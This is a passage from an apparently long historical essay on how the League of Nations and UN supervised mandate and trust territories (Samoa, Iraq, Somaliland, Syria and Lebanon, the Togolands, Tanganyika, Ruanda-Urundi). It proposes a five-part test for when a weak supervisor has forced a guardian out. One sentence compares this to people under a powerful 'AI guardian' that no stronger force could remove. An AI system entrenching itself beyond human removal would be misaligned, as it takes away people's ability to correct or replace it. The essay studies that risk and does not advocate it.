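On 28 December 1929, New Zealand police fired on a Mau procession in Apia, the capital, and killed at least eight Samoans, among them the high chief Tupua Tamasese Lealofi III. Eighteen months earlier, the Commission had told New Zealand that the movement was the work of agitators and that the government needed more force, though it had not asked for anything like the shooting. New Zealand adopted a more conciliatory policy only after its own voters elected a Labour government in 1935.

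Pedersen attributes the Commission's attitude to race. In a Toynbee Prize Foundation interview, *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), she points out that Samoa had representative institutions, a working economy and almost universal literacy. Yet Leopoldo Palacios of Spain was the only member who saw that the Mau resembled the national movements of the Baltic states or the Balkans. The other members were independent of New Zealand and had plenty of information, including the petition, but they shared New Zealand's belief that Samoans were not fit to rule themselves. The procedure did nothing to correct this belief, since petitioners could complain about how a guardian ruled but could not challenge the mandate itself.

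Public criticism also depended on an audience, which the guardians tried to limit. In 1922 a New Zealand delegate, Francis Bell, objected that the Commission had addressed its report to the public instead of the Council. The members replied that they owed their advice to the Council but that it would be regrettable to keep it from the public. They still sent their criticisms to the mandatory and the Council first, and did not discuss the Bondelswarts at their public meeting in 1923. For more than a decade the League's Assembly, where every member state had a seat, debated the Commission's work each year, and newspapers reported the debates. Pedersen notes that this ended after Germany left the League, when only the Council reviewed the reports.

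### Guardians but not sovereigns

The Covenant did not state who was sovereign over a mandated territory. This mattered because a sovereign can annex, cede or merge its land as it likes, while a guardian presumably cannot. The Commission had to interpret the mandates whenever a practical question depended on who was sovereign, and its interpretations gradually separated the territories from the empires around them.

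The League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Third Session of the Commission* (1923) gives several early examples. A state that had a treaty with a class C mandatory refused to apply it to the mandated territory, arguing that the territory was a distinct entity in international affairs even though the mandatory ran it as part of its own. The Commission accepted this reasoning, although the inhabitants lost the benefit of such treaties, and asked League members to extend the benefits voluntarily. It also decided unanimously that a mandatory could not normally recruit the inhabitants into forces serving elsewhere, although the French mandates in Togoland and Cameroon contained an exception. In the same year the Council also gave the native inhabitants of class B and C territories a status distinct from that of the mandatory's own nationals.

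The Commission was careful to interpret the mandates without setting policy. One mandatory had asked whether it could assign rival Christian missions to separate districts to keep the peace. The members thought that prescribing a policy would exceed their duties, but they said they would not criticize restrictions that public order required and would consider any that went further a breach of the mandate. The mandatory still made the decision, knowing how the Commission would judge it.

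South Africa resisted this approach more than anyone. *The Guardians* (Gallagher 2015), a review of Pedersen's book of the same name, mentions a South African law that claimed "full dominion" in South West Africa. A 1926 agreement between South Africa and Portugal on the border with Angola also described South Africa as possessing sovereignty over the territory, subject to the mandate. The Commission questioned the wording, and after several years of correspondence the Council took the view that the mandatory did not hold sovereignty in the traditional sense. Nobody ever settled who did hold it, but the practical consequence, according to The Nation, was that a guardian could not lawfully change a territory's status on its own.

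This kept South West Africa legally separate from South Africa. Decades later, that separation gave the United Nations and the International Court of Justice a basis for demanding that South Africa leave. But it did not improve daily life in the territory, where South Africa continued to take land for white settlers.

### Changes that needed consent

The Council could in principle block a change to the terms of a mandate by withholding its agreement. But most of what a colonial government did, such as taxing dogs or arresting vagrants, didn't change the terms and needed no one's permission. Even on larger matters, a guardian could argue that its plan already fell within the mandate.

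Belgium made this argument about Ruanda-Urundi (now Rwanda and Burundi) when it passed a law in 1925 joining the territory's administration to that of the Belgian Congo. The Commission persuaded the Council to criticise the plan. Belgium went ahead with a shared administration, but Ruanda-Urundi kept its own legal personality, and Belgium could not treat it as another province of the Congo.

A similar British plan for Tanganyika went less far. Leo Amery, the colonial secretary in the later 1920s, wanted a "closer union" of Tanganyika with Kenya and Uganda. The Tanganyika mandate gave Britain some legal ground for this, because it allowed a customs, fiscal and administrative union or federation with neighbouring British territories, provided that the union did not infringe the mandate. Members of the Commission feared that under a common government the territory would exist separately only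 in the annual reports. Germany, which had joined the League in 1926, also protested, because it still hoped to recover its colonies and a merger would have made this harder.

The British government dropped the idea after a committee of both houses of parliament advised against it in 1931. Objections in Geneva had made the plan more awkward, but it also faced opposition elsewhere. Donald Cameron, Tanganyika's governor, disliked it, and Africans and Indians in the region feared it would put them under the power of Kenya's white settlers. We can't say how Britain would have acted if the League had been the only obstacle. Britain later shared some services between the territories, including the post, without merging their governments.

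The Commission came closest to a formal refusal over Palestine. It had already disagreed with Britain there after the riots of August 1929. A British inquiry cleared the Palestine administration of responsibility, but the Commission thought the administration had lacked vigour, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Mandates Body Disagrees with Shaw Inquiry Freeing Palestine Administration of Riot Blame*. In May 1939, after three years of Arab revolt, Britain issued a White Paper that limited Jewish immigration to 75,000 people over five years. After that, further immigration would need Arab agreement, and Palestine was to become independent within ten years. The mandate, however, required Britain to facilitate Jewish immigration and the establishment of a Jewish national home.

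The seven members of the Commission who considered the White Paper in June agreed that it did not fit the interpretation they had always placed on the mandate. Four concluded that the policy did not conform to the mandate at all. The other three, from Britain, France and Portugal, thought circumstances justified it as long as the Council did not object. The Council was due to take up the question in September, but war broke out first, and the Council never ruled. Britain carried out the immigration limits anyway.

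The Council probably would not have stopped Britain even in peacetime, because it normally acted by unanimity and Britain and France both had seats. A refusal also would not have protected the wards as a whole, since they wanted opposite things. Jews were trying to escape persecution in Europe, and Arabs feared becoming a minority in their own country. The Commission's majority was defending the text of the mandate, which favoured the Jewish claim over the Arab one.

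### Japan leaves with its islands

The strongest penalty would have been to take a territory away, but the Commission showed little wish to create a procedure for doing so. The League of Nations' 1923 report records a complaint that investors were reluctant to lend to mandated territories because some people believed a mandate could be revoked. The Commission proposed that the League reassure lenders by promising that any new mandatory would honour the old one's debts, and it called a transfer a "very remote contingency", even though the belief that mandates were revocable could have put pressure on the guardians.

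Japan held the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall Islands in the Pacific under a class C mandate, which forbade it to build fortifications there. In March 1933, after the League's Assembly condemned its conquest of Manchuria, in north-eastern China, Japan gave notice that it would leave the League, and the withdrawal took effect two years later. Because Japan governed the islands in the League's name, leaving seemed to weaken its claim to keep governing them. Japan argued that it had received the islands from the victorious Allies, not from the League.

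The League did not try to remove Japan as the islands' mandatory power. Japan kept sending annual reports for a few years, and the Commission kept examining them. Its members asked about harbour works that might have had a military purpose, but Japan's denial was the only evidence they had. Japan lost the islands only when forces from the United States, which had never belonged to the League, captured or isolated them during the Second World War.

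The United Nations Charter also provided no means of dismissing an administering authority, and any change to a trusteeship agreement required the consent of the states directly concerned. The UN General Assembly eventually revoked South Africa's mandate over South West Africa, but South Africa did not leave the territory.

### Cover for empire, or a constraint on it

Historians and lawyers draw quite different conclusions from this record. Anghie argues that the mandates system continued colonial rule by other means. International officials gathered detailed knowledge of the territories, treated economic development as the measure of good government, and helped prepare the inhabitants for an independence that would leave them subordinate in the world economy. On this view, supervision made empire more systematic and respectable, so its failure to restrain the guardians is not very surprising.

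Pedersen partly agrees. She says in the Toynbee Prize Foundation interview that mandated territories were not, as a rule, better governed than colonies. In her view, the system mattered because it moved arguments about colonial rule into an international forum, where guardians had to defend themselves before rivals and critics. She had seen a similar effect in her earlier research on child slavery in Hong Kong, an ordinary British colony. British officials introduced legislation there partly to forestall interference from the League and keep their freedom to set policy.

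In *A World Made Safe for Empire*, another review of Pedersen's book, Greenberg doubts that the arguments in Geneva changed much. He writes that guardians learned to describe their policies in the League's language and then largely carried on as before. They valued the Commission because it could give them legitimacy with other Europeans. The hearing on Samoa supports his view, since New Zealand left it with a stronger case for repression than it had brought.

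A famine in Belgian-ruled Rwanda fits both interpretations. It began in 1928, and Gallagher recounts that the Commission's attention forced Belgium to provide food aid. The Belgians also had local chiefs conscript people to grow food, and defended the forced labour in Geneva as a native tradition. By the time the famine ended in 1930, 40,000 Rwandans had died and another 100,000 had fled. The Commission congratulated itself on having made a guardian obey. Pressure from Geneva probably saved some lives, but Belgium chose how to respond, and the Commission accepted an abusive method because the Belgians had justified it in acceptable terms.

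The guardians' behaviour is some evidence for Pedersen's view. If public argument had done them no harm, they would have had little reason to fight the longer questionnaire in 1926 or to send senior officials to Geneva. But the harm was usually too small to change how they governed, and they could reduce it by getting better at arguing.

The supervisors had more success in preventing annexation. South Africa, Belgium and Britain each tried to bind a mandated territory more closely to their own possessions, but none of them annexed it. In 1939, however, France let Turkey absorb Alexandretta, a district of northern Syria, although the mandate forbade France to cede any territory. Some guardians might not have annexed their mandates even without the League, but the Dominions had openly asked for annexation in 1919, and South Africa asked again in 1946.

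Annexation was easier to prevent than bad government because a guardian could not complete it alone. The guardian needed other states to recognise the new border, and the League could help to deny that recognition by refusing to agree. Schools, wages and policing, however, depended on the guardian's own officials and money. Valentine Dannevig of Norway spent her years on the Commission pressing mandatories to educate the people they governed, and in the end doubted that she had achieved anything. The Nation reports that in South West Africa 90 per cent of the small education budget went to the white inhabitants.

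## What counts as a forced exit: Iraq, Somalia, Syria and Lebanon

The League and the United Nations made it harder for a guardian to annex a territory, but a guardian that can't annex a territory can still go on governing it. Some guardians did leave while one of the two bodies was supervising them. To tell whether the supervisor brought that about, we need to settle what would count as evidence. A departure is a forced exit if it meets five conditions:

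1. The guardian wanted to stay.
2. The supervisor demanded that it leave.
3. The guardian actually left.
4. It left when it did because of what the supervisor had done.
5. No party stronger than the guardian did the compelling.

If we ignored what the guardian wanted and what the supervisor demanded, we would credit supervisors with departures that guardians had planned for their own reasons. The guardian must also actually leave. A ruling that its authority has ended may change little if its army stays, as South Africa's did in South West Africa. Because the European empires eventually gave up most of their colonies, supervised or not, we also have to ask when the guardian would have left if the supervisor had done nothing.

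The condition about stronger parties is there because the supervisors were weak. When a more powerful army removes a guardian, we learn only that a stronger force can do so. People under an AI guardian more capable than any human institution might have no such army to call on.

### Britain asks to leave Iraq

Iraq became independent in October 1932, the only mandated territory to do so before the Second World War. This may be a less clear success for the League than it looks, because Britain had been trying to end the mandate for years while the Permanent Mandates Commission doubted that Iraq was ready. In *The Termination of the A Mandates*, Norman Bentwich (1933) called it "a remarkable spectacle" that a British representative was trying to persuade the Commission to release Britain's own ward.

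Britain governed Iraq under an October 1922 treaty with King Faisal, who promised to follow British advice on important matters that affected Britain's international and financial interests. According to *The Emancipation of Iraq from the Mandates System* (Evans, 1932), the League's Council accepted the treaty in September 1924 as a way of giving effect to Article 22 of the Covenant. The treaty was due to expire by 1928, but when the Council awarded the disputed northern province of Mosul to Iraq in 1925, it required the treaty to run for 25 years unless Iraq joined the League sooner.

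Iraq itself pressed for an earlier end to the mandate. Its government resented any continued control, and in 1927 Britain agreed to support Iraq's admission to the League in 1932 if the country made satisfactory progress. Bentwich recounts that this failed to satisfy national feeling, so in 1929 Britain dropped the condition.

Britain could be generous because it expected to keep much of what it valued. It signed a new treaty of alliance with Iraq in June 1930, to take effect when Iraq entered the League. The treaty let the Royal Air Force stay at two places for 25 years to protect the air route to India, and British troops at two others for five years. Boards of British and Iraqi nominees would run the railways and the port of Basra for a time. The Iraq Petroleum Company, in which British firms had a large share, kept its concession in the northern oilfields and would pay the government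 at least £400,000 a year. Bentwich compared the military arrangements to those between client and suzerain states in the Middle Ages.

Britain therefore wanted to stop being Iraq's guardian without giving up its position there. Under the 1930 treaty, it would keep its bases but would no longer have to report to Geneva or be responsible for Iraq's internal government. A guardian's willingness to leave may depend a good deal on which advantages it can keep and which duties it can shed.

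### What the League required in June 1931

The Covenant did not specify when a people could stand alone, so in January 1930 the League's Council asked the Commission to suggest general conditions for ending a mandate. Although Iraq had prompted the request, the Council later told the Commission to consider the problem in general and not the case of Iraq.

Three members wrote papers on the question, and in Bentwich's summary all three gave the guardian the main part in the decision. D. F. W. van Rees of the Netherlands, the vice-chairman, thought that the Council could end a mandate only at the mandatory's request. Frederick Lugard, the British member, held that only the mandatory could judge whether the new state had the ability and the right spirit. Count de Penha Garcia of Portugal attached great importance to the mandatory's initiative or consent, because it would still have a moral responsibility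 after it left. If van Rees was right, the League could not lawfully demand that a guardian leave, so no departure under the League could have been a forced exit.

The Commission's answer appears in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931). It required a territory to have:

- a settled government and an administration that could keep essential services running;
- the ability to maintain its territorial integrity and political independence;
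- the ability to keep the peace throughout the territory;
- enough money for the normal needs of government;
- laws and courts that would give "equal and regular justice to all".

These were sensible things to want in a new state, but a guardian controlled them. It ran or advised the administration, trained the army and approved the budget. The Commission set no deadline for a guardian to bring a territory up to standard and proposed no penalty for failure. A guardian that wanted to stay could therefore have cited its own neglect of the courts or the police as a reason.

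The Commission also wanted the new state to give the League formal guarantees that it would protect racial, linguistic and religious minorities and allow freedom of worship. The other guarantees, mostly for outsiders, covered the legal privileges of foreigners, the work of missionaries, debts that the mandatory had properly incurred, existing legal rights, and treaties that the mandatory had applied to the territory. The Commission also thought it desirable for the state to give all League members its most favourable trading terms for a transitional period, if they did the same. Some members had wanted equal trading access to last permanently. Neither list required the inhabitants to vote on independence or on who would govern them afterwards.

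### Britain vouches for Iraq

The Commission said that whether a people was fit for independence was a question of fact, which only "careful observation" over a sufficient period could settle, but its members had not observed Iraq. Pedersen recounts that Britain successfully opposed a fact-finding mission and instead supplied a selective report on Iraq's progress. Some British officials privately doubted what their government was saying in Geneva.

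The report covered 1920 to 1931. Bentwich notes that the number of senior British officers in the administration had fallen from 364 to 118, and the number of Indian officers from 2,035 to 36. Forty-six people had gained experience as ministers. In 1930 the British high commissioner had commented on only 9 per cent of the 450 resolutions the ministry sent him. These figures showed that Iraqis were running more of the government, but not how it treated people who had not wanted to belong to the new state.

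About half a million Kurds and 40,000 Assyrians lived mainly in the north. The Assyrians were Christians and mostly refugees from Turkey. Many Kurds wanted autonomy or their own state. In June 1931 William Rappard, the Swiss member, reported on eight Kurdish petitions that complained of heavy taxes, intimidation and violence during elections. Britain replied that the alleged abuses were imaginary or that the victims had brought them on themselves. Rappard wrote that he had never felt the weakness of the Commission's procedure more keenly than in this "jungle of assertions, denials and explanations".

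He still recommended accepting Britain's assurances, because the Commission could not carry out an impartial investigation. But he did not think this settled the matter. If the Kurds were discontented while Britain was there to restrain the government, he asked, would they not be more discontented after Britain left? The League of Nations records that the members also discussed placing a resident League representative in Iraq to watch over the minorities.

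Sir Francis Humphrys, the high commissioner, tried to remove these doubts in June by telling the Commission that if Iraq proved unworthy of confidence, "the moral responsibility must rest with His Majesty's Government". The Commission wrote in its special report to the Council (League of Nations, *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session*, 1931) that it could not have contemplated ending the mandate without this declaration.

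In its special report, the Commission was unusually frank about how little it knew. It had not been able to observe first-hand how Iraq's administration worked or in what spirit officials applied the laws. It relied on Britain's statement that Iraq had a settled government, having "no information which would justify a contrary opinion". It accepted Britain's word in much the same way on whether the army and police could keep order. The lack of contrary information was weaker evidence because the Commission had not been able to look for any.

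Iraq could not defend itself against a foreign attack with its own forces. The Commission decided that Iraq still met the requirement, because it would have the League's protection and an alliance with Britain. The members found parts of that alliance "somewhat unusual", but concluded that it did not explicitly infringe Iraq's independence.

Their doubts did affect the terms of release. The 1930 treaty with Britain had not mentioned minorities, and the Commission asked Iraq to accept obligations to them, guaranteed by the League. Minorities could petition the League, and any member of the Council could report a violation. Iraq could not change the obligations without the consent of a Council majority, and the Permanent Court of International Justice could settle disputes. The Commission did not ask for a resident representative. Iraq gave its pledges in a formal declaration in 1932, and the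 League then admitted it.

In August 1933, ten months later, the Iraqi army killed hundreds of Assyrians, most notoriously in the village of Simele. The pledges had given the Assyrians a way to complain to the League but no protection from soldiers. Humphrys's promise did not commit Britain to any specific action, and the League could only look for a place outside Iraq for the survivors to settle.

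The massacre showed that the Commission had been right to worry about the minorities, but it did not show that a longer mandate would have kept them safe. It also makes it harder to judge supervisors by how many guardians leave, because resisting a departure can be responsible if the guardian is handing some of its wards to people who may harm them. But nobody forced Britain out of Iraq. It wanted to go, and the Commission never asked it to. Bentwich reports that Rappard welcomed the release as a rare voluntary concession by a stronger party to a weaker one.

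### Ten years for Italian Somaliland

Italian Somaliland, most of today's Somalia, left its guardian's control on a timetable the United Nations had fixed before the trusteeship began. Italy had lost the colony in the Second World War, and Britain had administered it since 1941. In their 1947 peace treaty with Italy, the victorious powers agreed to accept the General Assembly's recommendation on the colony's future. The Assembly could therefore decide who would govern the territory, a power the League never had over the mandates.

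Several delegations opposed returning Somaliland to Italy. New Zealand preferred direct administration by the UN and doubted that the inhabitants wanted the Italians back. But too many states had already committed themselves to an Italian trusteeship, so the opponents settled for limits on it. The UN General Assembly's *Question of the Disposal of the Former Italian Colonies* (1949) recommends that Somaliland become an independent sovereign state ten years after the Assembly approves a trusteeship agreement. The same resolution gave Libya, another former Italian colony, independence by the beginning of 1952 without a trusteeship.

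An earlier draft had let the Assembly decide otherwise when the ten years were up. Delegates deleted those words, which removed the most obvious way to extend Italy's stay. Somaliland would become independent regardless of the state of its courts, army or finances, whereas Iraq had to satisfy the League on all three. The new state might not be ready, but the guardian knew how long it had to prepare the territory and could not gain more time by preparing it badly.

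The Assembly also created an Advisory Council, based in Mogadishu, with representatives from Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines. Its job was to "aid and advise" the Italian administration, and its members could speak in the UN Trusteeship Council when it discussed Somaliland. The League had no similar body in Iraq. The arrangement did not always work as intended, and in 1952 the Trusteeship Council said it hoped all three members would stay in the territory long enough to do their work effectively.

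Italy took over Somaliland provisionally in April 1950, and the General Assembly approved the trusteeship agreement on 2 December, according to a record of the UN Trusteeship Council. This set the deadline for December 1960, and a speaker at one meeting said that "only seven years and five months" remained. As the date approached, Italy had to arrange the transfer of every function of government. The *Memorandum of the United Nations Advisory Council* reviewed those arrangements and set out the opinions of the Somali Legislative Assembly and the political parties. Somaliland became independent on 1 July 1960, five months early, and united with the neighbouring British protectorate.

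Urbano, in *Italy, The United Nations and Somali Nationalism*, contrasts this with most African colonies, where independence followed a national struggle, without a date announced in advance. Italy would probably have taken its colony back on looser terms if the Assembly had offered them. But it accepted the ten-year limit and did not try to stay longer, so the United Nations never had to force it out.

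The UN's influence was greatest in 1949, when Italy wanted something that only the Assembly could recommend. By 1960 Italy had its own officials in the territory, and the UN had three advisers in Mogadishu. We do not know what the UN could have done if an Italian government had changed its mind about independence. The UN might have had great difficulty holding Italy to its promise, but that government would have had to explain itself to the whole Assembly and to Somalis who had been expecting independence for a decade.

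### British troops and the end of French rule in the Levant

France, unlike Italy, tried hard to stay. At first it seemed ready to follow Britain's example in Iraq. In June 1931 its representative told the Permanent Mandates Commission that developments pointed to the end of the mandate for Syria and Lebanon "at a not very distant date", according to the League of Nations. France signed treaties with both countries in 1936 that would have led to independence, but the French parliament never ratified them. The League did not make France honour them, and the mandates system largely stopped working after war broke out in 1939.

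In June 1941 British and Free French forces invaded Syria and Lebanon to remove the administration loyal to the Vichy regime, which was collaborating with Germany. The Free French commander, General Georges Catroux, proclaimed the two territories independent, and Britain endorsed the proclamation. But the following month the Free French leader, Charles de Gaulle, told the American consul general in Beirut that his forces were there to "uphold and continue" France's rights (U.S. Department of State, 1941). A proclamation of independence is therefore not enough to count as an exit. French officials and troops stayed for almost five more years.

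In November 1943 the Lebanese parliament tested the promise by voting to remove France's powers from the constitution. Jean Helleu, the senior French official in the territory, had the president and several ministers arrested. De Gaulle called the affair "nothing but an incident" and said that Lebanon would get its independence "in conformity with the terms of the mandate", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Crisis in Lebanon* (1943). The mandate gave him an argument for delay, even though the League could not supervise it.

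Britain, which had a large army in the region, first urged the French to withdraw Helleu and free the prisoners, then threatened them. Cordell Hull (1943), in *Roosevelt Papers*, told President Roosevelt that Richard Casey, Britain's minister in the Middle East, had instructions to give Catroux a deadline of ten o'clock on Sunday morning for releasing the prisoners and recalling Helleu. If the French missed it, Britain would arrange to declare martial law, free the men itself and let the Lebanese parliament meet again. A British message in the U.S. Department of State's *Roosevelt Papers* proposed withdrawing recognition from de Gaulle's committee and ceasing to arm French troops in North Africa if he refused.

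The French gave way on both points. On 1 December a British minister told parliament that constitutional government was working again in Lebanon, and tactfully thanked Catroux for his statesmanship (Hansard, 1943). Catroux did favour conciliation, but he was negotiating under a British ultimatum.

The final crisis came in Syria in May 1945. France wanted treaties that would secure its position in Syria and Lebanon before it gave up control, and it sent more troops when talks were about to begin. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, had warned de Gaulle that people would see this as an attempt to make the two countries sign under duress. Churchill told parliament that the troops began to arrive on 17 May and that the Syrian and Lebanese governments broke off the talks (Hansard, 1945). Riots in Aleppo on 20 May killed three French soldiers and at least ten civilians, and a week later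 serious fighting broke out in Hama.

French forces shelled Damascus on and off from the evening of 29 May until the morning of the 31st. Churchill gave approximate official figures of 80 gendarmes and 400 civilians killed. But the Syrians were making the country very hard for France to hold. French troops had already left the citadel in Aleppo, and Syrians had taken French officers prisoner in the Druze region, where the revolt of 1925 had begun, according to Hansard (1945).

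Syria's president and government appealed to Britain, not to the League, and reminded the British that they had endorsed the promise of independence. On 31 May Churchill told de Gaulle that he had ordered the British commander in the Middle East to intervene, and asked that French troops cease fire and return to their barracks "to avoid collision between British and French Forces". The next day the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that the French commander in Syria had informed the British the previous night that Paris had instructed him not to oppose the order (Hansard, 1945).

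De Gaulle blamed British interference for the unrest and said he had ordered a ceasefire late on 30 May, before Britain acted. Churchill answered that London had known nothing of such an order and that the shelling had continued the next morning. De Gaulle may have been right about the order, but a ceasefire alone would not have sent his troops back to barracks or ended France's claim to a special position. Britain had the forces on the spot to insist that the troops return to barracks, and France could hardly enforce its claim with them confined there.

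Britain did not act as the League's agent. In both crises it cited its endorsement of the 1941 promise and the danger that disorder would pose to the war effort. By 1945 it was especially worried about communications for the war against Japan. Churchill told parliament that Britain recognised France's special position in the two countries but would not enforce that position. Britain was also a rival empire with its own interests in the Middle East, which is one reason de Gaulle did not believe its assurances.

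Syria and Lebanon, both founding members of the United Nations, asked the Security Council in February 1946 to have all remaining French and British troops withdrawn. France's foreign minister, Georges Bidault, reminded the Council that his country had proclaimed their independence in 1941. According to a Security Council record, the Lebanese delegate replied that he needed to add "a few shadows" to this picture.

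The United States proposed a mild resolution. Its text, the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (1946), expresses confidence that the British and French troops will leave "as soon as practicable" and asks the parties to negotiate. Loy Henderson (1946), an American official, wrote in a telegram that the Syrian delegate had asked for the resolution in a pencilled note during the meeting. The Syrians apparently feared that a weaker Dutch proposal would otherwise pass. The Soviet Union, which wanted stronger wording, vetoed the American text, but Britain and France agreed to follow it anyway.

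This was a real concession, though its wording left France plenty of room to delay. In March a member of parliament asked Ernest Bevin, the new British foreign secretary, about a French proposal to keep troops in Lebanon until March 1947. Bevin replied that both governments had to leave as soon as practicable but that it was "not for us to determine" how long the French needed (Hansard, 1946). The last French troops left Syria in April 1946 and Lebanon by the end of the year.

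France's departure from Syria and Lebanon looks more like a forced exit than either Iraq or Somaliland, because France had wanted to stay. But the League, which supervised the mandate, had not demanded that France leave, and had practically ceased to function by the time it did. The people of the two countries made French rule hard to maintain, and a stronger army then stopped France from restoring it by force. The Security Council had never supervised the mandate, and it took up the matter only after France had lost control.

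### Is the test too strict?

A historian could reasonably object that hardly any departure would pass this test. Guardians usually leave for several reasons at once, and a supervisor may work mainly by adding to a guardian's other troubles. If we require the supervisor to have forced the exit alone, we will have decided before looking at the evidence that it failed.

A bankrupt guardian facing a revolt can still make a forced exit if it would have stayed longer had the supervisor done nothing. The exit fails the test only if the guardian's other troubles would have driven it out at about the same time, or if a stronger party compelled it to leave.

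Excluding stronger parties is more debatable. If a supervisor persuaded a great power to threaten a guardian and the guardian left, the supervisor would deserve some credit, since weak institutions often get their way by persuading strong ones. But its success would have required a stronger power that was willing to help, so we would learn little from it about a guardian that had no superior. In Syria and Lebanon, the League did not persuade the stronger power to act.

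Influence that falls short of force is still worth recording. A departure meets a weaker grade of the test if supervision advanced its date or shaped its terms, even when the guardian was willing to go or most of the pressure came from others. This grade could cover every supervised territory if a speech in Geneva or New York before the departure were enough, so we should be able to identify the date or term that changed and give some reason to think that the guardian would have chosen differently without supervision.

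Somaliland easily meets the weaker grade. The General Assembly set the date, removed the provision that might have postponed it, and made the deadline part of the bargain under which Italy returned. Italy might have left in the 1960s anyway, as other colonial powers did, but when it was asking for the territory in 1949, it was unlikely to have chosen 1960 as its departure date.

The League shaped the terms on which Iraq's mandate ended but did not make it end sooner. Britain announced in 1929 that the mandate would end in 1932, and it kept to that date. The treaty Britain had negotiated with Iraq without the League did not protect minorities, so Iraq's pledges to the League added protections, though within a year they had proved ineffective for the Assyrians.

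The evidence on Syria and Lebanon is thinner. The mandate committed France to preparing both countries for independence, which probably made it harder for de Gaulle to refuse outright, but it is difficult to name a date that changed as a result. The Security Council may have brought the final withdrawal forward by a few months, since French troops left Lebanon before the March 1947 date France had proposed. But Bevin also mentioned that France had difficulty moving heavy equipment, so the troops may have left early only because the move took less time than expected.

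## Trust territories whose administrators wanted more time

Italy knew when it took over Somaliland that it would have to leave within ten years. The other guardians had no deadline and generally did not want one. The General Assembly spent much of the 1950s asking them to set dates for leaving, and later made more specific demands of France, Belgium and Australia. If weak supervision ever led a reluctant guardian to leave early, it most likely did so in one of these territories.

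### Asking for dates

In January 1952 the Assembly invited every administrator except Italy to report how it was leading its territory to self-government or independence "in the shortest possible time", and how long it expected this to take. According to the United Nations' *Article 76*, the administrators left this information out of their annual reports. The Assembly repeated the request in 1953. A year later it urged them to build up representative bodies, which would make it easier to estimate a date for self-government or independence. In 1955 it passed a resolution, by 43 votes to 11 with 9 abstentions, complaining that the Trusteeship Council had also left the subject out of its report.

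The guardians were much stronger in the Council, where they held half the seats. Early in 1956 the Council voted on a proposal to invite them to report in time for the Assembly's next session. Supporters said a date would give hope to people who were increasingly insistent on independence. Opponents replied that nobody could objectively estimate how long a territory needed. They added that schools, health and the economy mattered as much as legislatures and elections, and that a special report would reduce all this to "sterile formulae". The Council tied seven to seven twice, so the proposal failed.

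Opponents of setting dates for independence were probably right that nobody could predict when a territory would be ready, but a date can also commit the administrator to leaving, as it did in Somaliland.

The Council agreed, by ten votes to two, that its committees should draft conclusions on each territory's progress towards self-government. It then recommended that several guardians set "successive intermediate targets and dates" for political, economic, social and educational progress. Guardians could accept this more easily, because they could meet a target for schools or local elections without saying when they would leave. Early in 1957, the Assembly found in resolution 1064 (XI) that the guardians had still not fixed a date for self-government or independence in the territories it had asked about.

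### Tanganyika

The mission that visited East Africa in 1954 estimated, with one member dissenting, that Tanganyika could reach self-government or independence within 20 years and Ruanda-Urundi within 25. According to the United Nations, Britain and Belgium maintained that there was no adequate evidence for those or any other time limits.

Britain reorganised Tanganyika's legislature to give Africans, Asians and Europeans equal representation, although Africans made up the vast majority of the population. The Trusteeship Council hoped this would lead to an early increase in the African share. The Tanganyika African National Union, founded in 1954, wanted much more. Its leader, Julius Nyerere, put its case to the Council in New York in 1955, and candidates the party supported swept the elections of 1958 and 1959. In January 1959 British ministers and governors still thought independence might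 come in about 1970, but Tanganyika became independent on 9 December 1961.

The supervisors had therefore also been too cautious. Their mission's estimate, which Britain thought rash, would have let Britain stay until 1974. Tanganyika's independence owed more to a party that Britain could not easily govern without, and to a change in British policy that soon led to independence for Uganda and Kenya as well, than to the supervisors.

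Britain left Tanganyika sooner than it had wanted, and no stronger power compelled it to. But the UN had asked Britain for a timetable without demanding that it leave by a certain year, and it is hard to show that the request brought independence forward. The evidence is thin even for the weaker grade, which requires only that supervision advanced the date or shaped the terms. The UN mission's estimate of when Tanganyika could be independent and the hearing in New York gave Nyerere some useful publicity, but his party would probably have won its elections without them.

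### The two Togolands

In Togoland, the guardians proposed ending the trusteeship before the UN did. Britain had run its part of Togoland together with the Gold Coast, which was about to become independent as Ghana. In 1954 Britain told the Assembly that it could not continue this arrangement once the Gold Coast governed itself. It argued that British Togoland was too small and poor to stand alone, and that its people would be self-governing if they joined Ghana as equal citizens. Some delegations doubted that absorption by a neighbour counted as self-government under Article 76 of the Charter.

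Britain accepted that it needed the Assembly's agreement to change or end its trusteeship over British Togoland, and it suggested that the UN find out what the inhabitants wanted. In a plebiscite under UN supervision in May 1956, a majority voted for union with the Gold Coast, although many people in the south of the territory voted against it. The territory became part of Ghana in March 1957. Nobody had to force Britain to leave, but the UN affected the terms by making the union depend on a vote.

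France, by contrast, wanted to end UN supervision of its part of Togoland while keeping its influence there. In 1956 it created an "autonomous republic" with its own government, but kept control of defence and foreign affairs. That October it held a referendum that offered a choice between this arrangement and continued trusteeship, but not independence. A large majority chose autonomy, and France asked the UN to end the trusteeship, but the General Assembly did not agree.

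The Assembly declined and sent a commission to study the territory. France then agreed to new elections under UN supervision, with universal suffrage. In April 1958 the party of Sylvanus Olympio, who had long campaigned at the UN for the Ewe people, defeated the government France had favoured. Olympio's government sought independence, which Togo gained on 27 April 1960.

France gave up control of Togo without facing a stronger power, although it had wanted to keep the territory in a close association. The Assembly had refused to release France from supervision but had not demanded that it leave by a set date. France was also about to grant independence to most of its African colonies, so Togo would probably have become independent in 1960 or soon afterwards anyway. The Assembly's refusal led to an election that changed who governed the territory, so Togo clearly meets the weaker grade, though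 it was not a forced exit. The Assembly had this influence because France needed its consent to end supervision. It had no comparable hold over a guardian content to leave the trusteeship agreement as it was.

### Ruanda-Urundi

Belgium had objected to a 25-year limit in 1954, but by 1960 it wanted to leave quickly. Violence had broken out in Rwanda in November 1959 between the Hutu majority and the Tutsi minority, which supplied the kings and most chiefs. Belgium, which had long ruled through the Tutsi elite, shifted its support to the Hutu parties. In June 1960 it gave independence to the neighbouring Congo, where the army mutinied within a week. Belgium then had little reason to keep two small and troubled kingdoms.

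The Assembly's main disagreement with Belgium was about how Belgium should leave Ruanda-Urundi. In December 1960 the Assembly asked it to postpone the elections planned for January, hold a conference of the parties and let refugees return. The Assembly also wanted the territory to become one state if possible. Belgium postponed the elections, but on 28 January 1961 Hutu leaders in Rwanda proclaimed a republic, and the Belgian administration worked with them. The main Hutu party won UN-supervised elections in September. Rwanda and Burundi became separate states on 1 July 1962, and the Assembly told Belgium to withdraw its remaining troops by 1 August.

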